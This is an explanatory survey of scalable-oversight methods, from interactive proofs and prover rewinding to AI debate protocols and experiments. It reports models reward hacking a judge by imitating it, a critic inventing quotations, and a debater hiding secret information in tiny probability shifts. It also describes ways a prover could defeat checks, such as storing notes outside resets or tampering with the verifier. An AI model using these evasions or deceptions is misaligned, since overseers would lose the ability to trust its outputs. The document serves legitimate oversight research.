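This theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, so it is of little use for checking real machines. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to check a calculation when the honest prover does only moderately more work than the calculation requires. They called this *delegating computation*.

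The prover and verifier treat the calculation as a series of layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer below. The prover states the output, and they use sum-check to turn this claim into a claim about the layer below. They repeat this until the claim is about the input, which the verifier has and can check the claim against. The verifier's time grows mainly with the length of the input and the number of layers, and hardly at all with the number of steps.

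The verifier saves nearly all of the work if a calculation has a trillion steps in a thousand layers, but none of it if every step depends on the previous one, because there are then as many layers as steps. The calculation also needs a regular structure, because the verifier has no time to read a trillion separate instructions.

### Two kinds of soundness

The error bound for sum-check holds however much computing power the prover has, because two different cubics can agree at no more than three points. This is called *statistical soundness*. A weaker guarantee, *computational soundness*, holds only against provers with limited computing power. People accept it because checking can then take much less work.

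Joe Kilian showed how in 1992. Computer scientists had found ways to rewrite a long proof so that any mistake affects many positions, and a verifier can detect it by reading a few positions at random. But a dishonest prover might wait to see which positions the verifier asks for and then make up suitable entries. Kilian's protocol prevents this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint:

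1. The prover calculates a fingerprint for each entry of the proof. It then calculates a fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and continues until a single fingerprint is left at the top.
2. It sends the top fingerprint to the verifier, who then asks for some entries at random.
3. With each entry, the prover sends the fingerprints that the verifier needs to recalculate the one at the top. For a proof with a million entries, this takes 20 fingerprints per entry.

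If the prover changed an entry after sending the top fingerprint, the recalculated fingerprint would almost always differ from the one it sent. But there are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share a fingerprint. A prover with unlimited computing power could find such files and choose between them after receiving the question. The protocol is sound only while such files are too hard for the prover to find.

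Engineers often remove the conversation by using the hash function to generate the verifier's questions. The prover then sends one short message, called a SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument). *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dishonest prover can retry in private until it gets questions it can answer. A typical SNARG therefore has to withstand about 2¹²⁸ steps of work. In a live conversation, the prover gets one attempt and the verifier sees it fail, so a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of error is small enough.

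### Hardness assumptions after 2026

In October 2026 AI systems disproved several assumptions about which problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that Claude discovered for 3SUM, which asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places from 3 to 2.9995, and refutes several related hypotheses. In November *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler algorithm for 3SUM and refuted a similar assumption about sums of any odd number of terms.

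These improvements are tiny at practical sizes. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting the new algorithm's overhead.

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables each. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. In the new algorithms, the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

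Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker assumption from 1990, remains plausible. It rules out algorithms whose exponent grows like *n*^0.99, or any other fixed power of *n* below 1. A related hypothesis about conditions of unlimited length is also still open. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) has no direct practical use. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this family gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

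Refuting one assumption can weaken another, though. Guan and colleagues cite an algorithm that builds on these refutations to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem faster. Many digital signatures and some SNARGs depend on that problem being hard.

In early October, before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, experts disagreed about how soon AI might threaten such signatures. Hu (2026), in *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？* ("Can AI that is good at mathematics break ciphers?"), reported that Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, thought elliptic-curve signatures might fail within months. Yehuda Lindell, who leads cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, replied that it was irresponsible to say this without evidence, though he accepted that AI might make a major advance in codebreaking.

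On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The next day, Abrams (2026) reported that the Ethereum Foundation considered ordinary wallets safe but a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash vulnerable to today's computers. The foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. The app pays out to anyone with a short cryptographic proof of an earlier deposit. If the weakness allows someone to forge such proofs, it is a failure of computational soundness.

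According to the joint statement, the findings don't affect the "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards institute. This is somewhat reassuring about Kilian's protocol, since one of those standards relies only on hash functions. Several others rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The statement's only comment on recent Anthropic papers about lattice cryptography is that the new weaknesses are unrelated to them.

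Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies will not publish their methods. An overseer who relies on computational soundness therefore can't judge a prover's abilities from published results, and the prover may be the first system that can break the assumption that soundness depends on. However, the overseer doesn't have to forecast the prover's abilities far ahead, because the prover has to cheat during the conversation, whereas someone who records an encrypted message today can wait twenty years for a way to read it.

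### Human judgement as an oracle

Statistically sound proofs don't require forecasting the prover's ability, but the verifier must be able to write the problem as a formula. In the example, the verifier finished by calculating *g*(2, 4, 3), although the original question involved only zeros and ones.

Suppose a contract has eight clauses, each labeled with three digits that are 0 or 1, and *g* is a lawyer's opinion of whether a clause is fair. The lawyer can give an opinion on clause (0, 1, 1), but there is no clause (2, 4, 3). A polynomial can extend the eight opinions to other points, but the verifier would generally need all eight to calculate the polynomial's value at a random point, and it could then add them up without the prover's help.

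Computer scientists call a source like the lawyer an *oracle*, because people can ask it questions but can't inspect how it arrives at the answers. A large database can also be an oracle. A proof *relativizes* if it works with every possible oracle. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize.

A better protocol can't fix this for all computations. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. For example, suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if the lawyer approves every one. A prover can change the result by lying about a single clause, and a verifier that asks the lawyer about 44 random clauses has only a 4.4% chance of including that one. Debate, in which two provers argue for opposite answers, avoids this obstacle if one of them is truthful.

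### Robust computations

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) keep a single prover and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when a small fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Whether a question is robust can depend on the contract. Suppose the question is whether the lawyer would approve more than half of a contract's 10,000 clauses. If she would approve 7,000, a prover has to falsify at least 2,000 answers, or 20% of them, to change the output. If she would approve only 5,010, ten false answers are enough.

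Robustness makes spot checks effective. If a wrong output requires more than 10% of the recorded answers to be false, 44 random samples miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time, as with the inspector's boxes. The protocol has three parts:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It proves that *if* the recorded answers are right, the output is the one it claimed. This part involves no oracle, so the earlier methods apply.
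3. The verifier chooses some recorded questions at random, puts them to the oracle, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

A dishonest prover could try to record easier questions than the computation produces. If it replaced an unfair clause with a harmless one, the lawyer's answer would match the record. The prover therefore also has to prove that the questions it reveals are the ones the computation produces. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, for example when the lawyer reads an appendix only if she has doubts about a clause. In that case, Chen and colleagues divide the questions into levels and check one level at a time.

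The prover must also be unable to alter the record after hearing which entries the verifier wants. Chen and colleagues give two ways to prevent this. One uses checksums, short summaries that restrict how the prover can change the record. This version is statistically sound, but part of the verifier's work grows with the total number of oracle questions. The other uses a hash tree like Kilian's. It removes that part of the work and takes a constant number of rounds, but it is only computationally sound.

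They also have a protocol for oracles that are themselves low-degree polynomials. A database can be put in this form by extending it to extra points, and the verifier then needs only one query, again with computational soundness. This doesn't help with the lawyer, who has no opinion at those points.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and an output means little if a few mistakes could reverse it. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works well against occasional mistakes, but less well when a single bad clause matters. If 100 lawyers judge each of the contract's 1,000 clauses, a prover can hide one bad clause by falsifying 51 of the 100,000 answers. To catch this 99% of the time, the verifier would need to sample about 9,000 answers, which is more work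 than having one lawyer read the whole contract.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues found a way to commit the prover to its record without cryptography. It works because an AI model, unlike a human suspect, can run on a machine that the verifier controls. The verifier saves a copy of the model's state once the model has finished its record. It asks for one entry, restores the saved copy, and asks for another. The restored model has no trace of the earlier question, so that question can't affect its answer. The model would therefore give only one answer for each position, as if it had written down the whole record in advance.

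Detectives get a similar effect by questioning two suspects in separate rooms, and computer scientists have studied proofs with several separated provers since 1988. In the standard method, one prover answers all the verifier's questions, and a second answers one of them, chosen at random, as a cross-check. With 50 questions, this can make the verifier 50 times less likely to catch a lie, a reduction that rewinding a single prover avoids.

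The resulting proof works for robust computations and is sound even if the prover has unlimited computing power. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on *ε*. The prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small neural network that guesses the digit from six of an image's pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the network on many sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether more than half of the guesses were a particular digit.

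The experiments used 50 images and increased the number of oracle questions from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The median number of questions the verifier asked the oracle stayed at about 76 because the robustness hardly changed. In a typical case, about 31% of the answers had to be false to make the output wrong. The chance that 77 random samples all miss the false answers is 0.69⁷⁷, or less than one in two trillion.

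At the largest size, the verifier took 0.12 times as long as direct calculation. Below about seven million questions, it was slower than direct calculation. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct calculation. These comparisons understate the benefit for slow oracles, because the experiment looked up the network's answers in a table. If each answer took an hour of a lawyer's time, the difference between asking 76 questions and asking 67 million would outweigh all other differences in time.

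But the experiment didn't need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority itself by showing the network about 76 random sets of pixels. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. They didn't test such a computation, and they selected images with a clear enough majority. The results therefore measure the protocol's overhead but don't show whether useful tasks are robust.

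The soundness guarantee holds only if the prover keeps no memory outside what the verifier resets. A model that can save a file on another server could record each question there and look it up after every reset. Its answers could then depend on one another, and the guarantee would fail. The same could happen if the model can send questions to the human expert who serves as the oracle, because the expert remembers earlier conversations. Guan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an oracle's answers never depend on earlier questions.

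### Models trained to prove their answers

A protocol with an untrusted prover is useful only if some model can act as the honest prover. Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train what they call *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier.

Suppose such a model outputs 12 as the largest number that divides both 84 and 60. It can also output the equation 12 = 3 × 60 − 2 × 84. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 12 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 3 × 60 − 2 × 84, which equals 12, so it can't be larger than 12.

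Chen and colleagues note that soundness has its usual definition here, while completeness only has to hold on average over typical questions. If training goes badly, the model will often fail to prove true answers, but it still won't get false ones accepted, because people wrote the verifier and training doesn't change it.

*Prover–verifier games* train both the prover and the verifier. In 2024 work by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, one prover learned to write correct solutions that a weaker model would accept, another learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it, and the weaker model learned to tell them apart. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that this training also made solutions easier to check for people who had little time.

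A trained verifier gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed one. It has learned to reject the false arguments its opponent found during training, and a more capable prover may find others. Theorists have studied when the best strategies in such games form a valid proof system, but relying on their results requires predicting that training will reach those strategies.

### A person questioning one model

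Zhang and colleagues replace the flawless verifier of the classical theorems with a person who makes mistakes. The model defends one fixed claim. In each round, the person asks for a detail and checks it. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out.

A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. A plausible explanation from the model does not count. For example, a conference organiser can check a schedule against a requirement chosen at random, such as that no speaker has two talks at the same time. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule violates at least one, the check exposes this with a probability of at least 1/*J*.

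The person can still follow up on the model's answers. But the model could use these follow-ups to steer the conversation away from a flaw, so every round must include a fixed chance of a random check.

More rounds make it less likely that a false claim passes, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose each round uses a check like Freivalds', which misses a false claim at most half the time, and the person makes a mistake in at most one check in ten. A false claim then passes each round at most 60% of the time, and six rounds bring this below 5%. But even if the model always responds adequately, a true claim is guaranteed to pass all six rounds only 53% of the time. If the person makes a mistake in at most one check in a hundred, five rounds are enough to keep false claims below 5%, and a true claim passes all five at least 95% of the time.

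Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps if each check becomes easy enough to do reliably. It helps little when there is only one flaw to find. With 200 requirements and one conflict, even a reviewer who makes no mistakes needs 598 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 200 in order would be better.

Zhang and colleagues have tested the protocol in simulations, but not with people. In the simulations, one language model questioned another about its answers to difficult science and general knowledge questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. In two further tests, a model deliberately defended wrong answers, and the questioner rejected most of them. Nobody has measured how often people make mistakes in such reviews, so an overseer who wants to use the guarantee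 has to estimate that rate.

### What the verifier still has to forecast

A statistically sound proof requires no prediction of how well the prover can reason or calculate, but what the prover can do outside the protocol still matters. A prover that can read the verifier's random numbers in advance, or tamper with the verifier's program, could convince the verifier of the false claim that the sum in the example is 13. Relying on the proof therefore requires predicting that the environment prevents both, just as relying on rewinding requires predicting that the model has nowhere to leave notes.

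The verifier also needs a value for *ε* to decide how many answers to sample. In the digit experiment, Guan and colleagues could calculate it exactly because they had already run the computation. An overseer who can't run the computation has to predict how close the result will be. If the overseer assumes that a wrong output requires 10% of the answers to be false, but the real figure is 0.1%, 44 samples could miss all the false answers about 96% of the time.

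Someone also has to predict how good the oracle's answers are, because the protocol ensures only that the output matches what the lawyer would have said. If she misreads a particular kind of clause, she will misread it in the spot checks too, so the prover's record will match her answers and the verifier will accept it.

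## Debate between two systems before a weaker judge

A single prover can hide one unfair clause in a 1,000-clause contract from a lawyer who makes only spot checks. A second system that had read the contract could point to the clause. The lawyer would then have to read only that clause to know that the contract was unacceptable.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be far less capable than either system, reads the exchange and decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

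"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so it can stay short even if a full discussion of beaches and weather would fill a book. A debater who abandons that line, for instance by switching to Hawaii, loses.

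Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They can prove this in some mathematical cases, but they say that only experiments can show where else it is true.

### Halving a disagreement

There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169, and the judge can add and can test whether a number is prime, but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above, and hers must add up to 169, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob says which one. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob again picks the wrong one, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For the primes below a billion, 30 rounds are enough. If Alice had given the true count,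 she could have defended every part of it.

The general form of such a debate is a statement with alternating choices:

there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, Alice chooses *x*₁, *x*₃ and so on, Bob chooses the others, and *H* is the judge's verdict, where 1 means Alice wins. Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob could say if the statement is true, and Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice could say if it is false. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form with an *H* that is quick to calculate, so debate between perfect players settles any problem in PSPACE.

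Interactive proofs with one prover also reach PSPACE, but they require the verifier to evaluate a polynomial at points such as (2, 4, 3), which don't correspond to any question a lawyer could judge. In a debate, *H* only has to judge an ordinary statement, such as "clause 612 is fair", so the argument still works when *H* is an oracle, including when it is a person.

The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues allowed them unlimited computing power. Bob has to count the primes himself to say which half of the range Alice has miscounted. With real systems, the honest side has to be about as capable as the dishonest one and able to find the winning reply.

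### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges, many on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, most of which had a remedy. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. If the debater is an AI, the remedy is to save a copy of it when it makes the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate.

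Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Fast tests show that such a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but can't say which, because anyone who reliably could would be able to factor the number. Splitting the claims further doesn't help, because almost every small range the judge looks at really does contain no factor.

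The dishonest debater can't find the flaw either, and doesn't need to. It can also answer that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake too, though it doesn't know where. A judge would then see two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error but can't point to one.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this trick. The physics debates worried them more, because they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a plausible smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, assumes that claim, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

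Honest arguments can look much the same. Two written out for comparison each had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been expanded. The largest disagreement about any final step was between probabilities of 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish a conclusion only if they could have argued for it in full, or if the argument for it still holds despite a few errors. That rules out much of what experts know, since an expert can have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to explain why to a layperson.

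### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob either accepts the argument or points to one bad step, and the judge looks only at that step. A false argument must contain a false step, and Bob can find it by checking the steps in order. The honest side therefore needs only moderate computing power, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

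The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. To judge a contract, a person might read a few sentences and leave the rest to the debaters, who predict what the person would say about each clause.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second protocol handles judgements that are partly random. For each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The two debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to pick yes or no with that probability. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by collecting many opinions. The number of opinions needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but the published formula gives about 20 million if errors in the steps carry over to the conclusion without growing. Researchers usually don't try to keep such numbers small in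 proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The length of the argument is a greater difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person can judge may be far too long to write, even if the AI's own reasoning was short. A system that writes software would have to explain how every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Splitting claims only where the debaters disagree would avoid the long explanation, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

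### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting claims into parts but gives Bob an easier job. He estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a part where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off his estimate was.

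Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number has no factors, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that one range contains a factor but not which, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice can't find the factor either, she can only pick a range at random and say that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, and the tenth time she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so Bob wins even though he never found the factor.

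If the number really has no factors, a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities. Alice would then gain 0.1 whichever range she picked. But if her argument had 1,000 parts, Bob could give each a probability of 99.9%, and her gain would almost disappear. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on a long list of claims all being true. This requirement is called *stability*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. For a claim that ten things are all true, *ρ* is 10.

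If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. It gives up completeness to preserve soundness because it cannot distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are co-authors on the July 2026 version.

Bob finds his probabilities by playing against Alice repeatedly and adjusting them until she can no longer exploit them. He needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts she splits a claim into. That term is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so she has to split each claim into only a few parts.

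### Picking a claim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the probabilities with a simpler check in October:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the answers combine, for example by majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
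3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and they repeat the procedure with it.
4. When a claim is small enough, the judge decides it. Alice wins if her answer was right.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support a certain assumption, and names 66 that she says do. If in fact most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking one that she is wrong about, even if he doesn't know which those are.

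If Alice says that 50 papers support the assumption, one false claim among them is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The sensitivity is 50 in this case, compared with 66/17, or about 3.9, when she claims 66 papers. With a limit of 4, Bob rejects the claim of 50 without checking any papers. The smallest number Alice can claim within this limit is 66, because 65 would give 65/16, which is just over 4.

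When some evidence counts for more, Bob picks it more often. Suppose a large trial has three votes and four small trials have one each, and Alice says that all five support her. If the majority is actually against her, her false claims carry at least four of the seven votes. Bob picks the large trial with probability 3/7 and each small one with probability 1/7, so he has at least a 4/7 chance of picking a false claim. In general, he can find probabilities that make his chance of picking a false claim at least one divided by the sensitivity.

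If a paper is too long to judge, Alice has to split her claim about it too. With three levels of splitting and a limit of 4, each run on a false claim has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of leading Bob to a false answer at the bottom. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never fails, so one failure is enough to reject the claim. The chance that a false claim goes undetected through 293 runs is at most (63/64)^293, just under 1%. Each run ends with one question to the judge, while checking everything could take 99³ = 970,299 questions.

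The method doesn't help with the contract in which all 1,000 clauses must be fair. That contract has a sensitivity of 1,000, so Bob would either reject it outright or need thousands of runs. Li and colleagues defend such rejections on much the same grounds as Chen and colleagues defend their robustness requirement for a single prover, which also keeps the sensitivity low.

### Honest play that works against anyone

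The probability protocol and the random one accept the same class of arguments but offer different guarantees. With probabilities, Bob has a winning reply to each strategy Alice might use, but he may need a different reply for each one. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, paper beats someone who always plays rock and scissors beats someone who always plays paper, but no single move beats both. Game theorists call the outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium* when one player commits to a strategy first and the other then chooses the best reply.

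In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob plays the same way against every Alice. Honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument also wins against any Bob. The guarantee covers each individual question, while the earlier guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so debaters could still go wrong on a small fraction of them.

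An overseer has less to predict when Bob picks at random, because Bob needs only the rule for combining the answers and a source of random numbers. If Bob used probabilities instead, someone would have to forecast that training will keep his replies up to date as Alice changes. For majority votes, a short program could take Bob's place, so nobody would have to train a second system.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least 4 at each of three levels, Bob and the judge together need answers to at least 63 questions about human judgement to be right 99% of the time. This assumes they can only ask questions, not inspect how a person arrives at an answer. The IP = PSPACE result depends on looking inside the computation, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

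### Experiments with hidden evidence

The theorems describe ideal debaters, so researchers have also measured whether debates help judges in practice. Irving and colleagues began with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels, and two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to support competing answers. The judge was 59.4% accurate when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

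Later experiments used questions about long stories that the judge couldn't read. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument between people didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates, in which human debaters could quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong in half the cases. Zhang and colleagues note that judges made many of their mistakes under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

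In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate and 60% without it, while weaker models acting as judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on tasks where the judge could see all the evidence, such as mathematics and programming. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier gains probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge hadn't seen, and such quotes are less useful to an overseer who lacks ability.

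### When a critic helps

Consultancy is also a weak baseline if it forces the expert to argue for an answer the expert thinks is wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the first model defend its own answer and let a critic decide whether to agree, and they showed the judge the whole problem. They tested five pairs of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 logic puzzles.

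The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Where it helped, most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from one good critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no difference.

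Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their result gives overseers something to measure before relying on a critic.

Very weak judges may do better if the two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 2.8% and 3.7% worse than debate for two groups of stronger judges.

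### Judges who start with an opinion

Human judges usually already have an opinion on the question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims, using human judges and four kinds of model judge. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy with all five kinds of judge. Accuracy was highest, at 78.5%, when model judges played particular people and the debaters knew who those people were.

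Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, taking three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Humans made 507 judgements and models made more than 75,000. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after the debate. The model judges in the table had no planted beliefs.

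| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes are statistically significant for people after a debate, voting groups, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. A debate made people more accurate, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher, at 75%, among people who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

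Discussing the debate afterwards did not help human judges, and it sometimes made model judges worse. In panels of seven copies of one model, 16.5% of judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer, while only 8.6% of those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs. Discussion worked better in panels of different models, where 11.1% of outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer and 27.8% of those who were wrong corrected theirs.

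The debaters in these experiments were not trained to win. An overseer who wants to train systems through debate also needs to know what happens as those systems adapt to the judge.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Models that train on a judge's verdicts often learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

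Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge. It did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

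The debates were less honest than one would expect from the accuracy figures. Kenton and colleagues told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway, because only attacks earned rewards. In early trials without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, which impressed the judge. A limit of at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

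When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage, even though its replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues now think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training leads them to exploit the judge. The solver still improved, which is encouraging, but only in mathematics, where a confident false statement is easier to expose than in a policy dispute.

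### What else a judge learns

Suppose a debater correctly argues that a drug works, and thirty sound studies support this. The debater could cite only the studies that one company paid for. The judge would reach the right verdict but might also form too high an opinion of the company.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They give a debater an official aim of winning and a hidden aim, and ask how far it can pursue the hidden aim while still winning often enough. In their main example, the hidden aim is to pass on information about something that isn't part of the debate.

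Holland and colleagues use the protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step. Her numbers only have to be accurate within a small margin, because the judge can't measure them exactly. If the true probability is 50%, she might state 50.1% when some secret fact is true and 49.9% when it is false. Each step reveals very little secret information, but they show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even though every statement passes inspection and the verdict is right.

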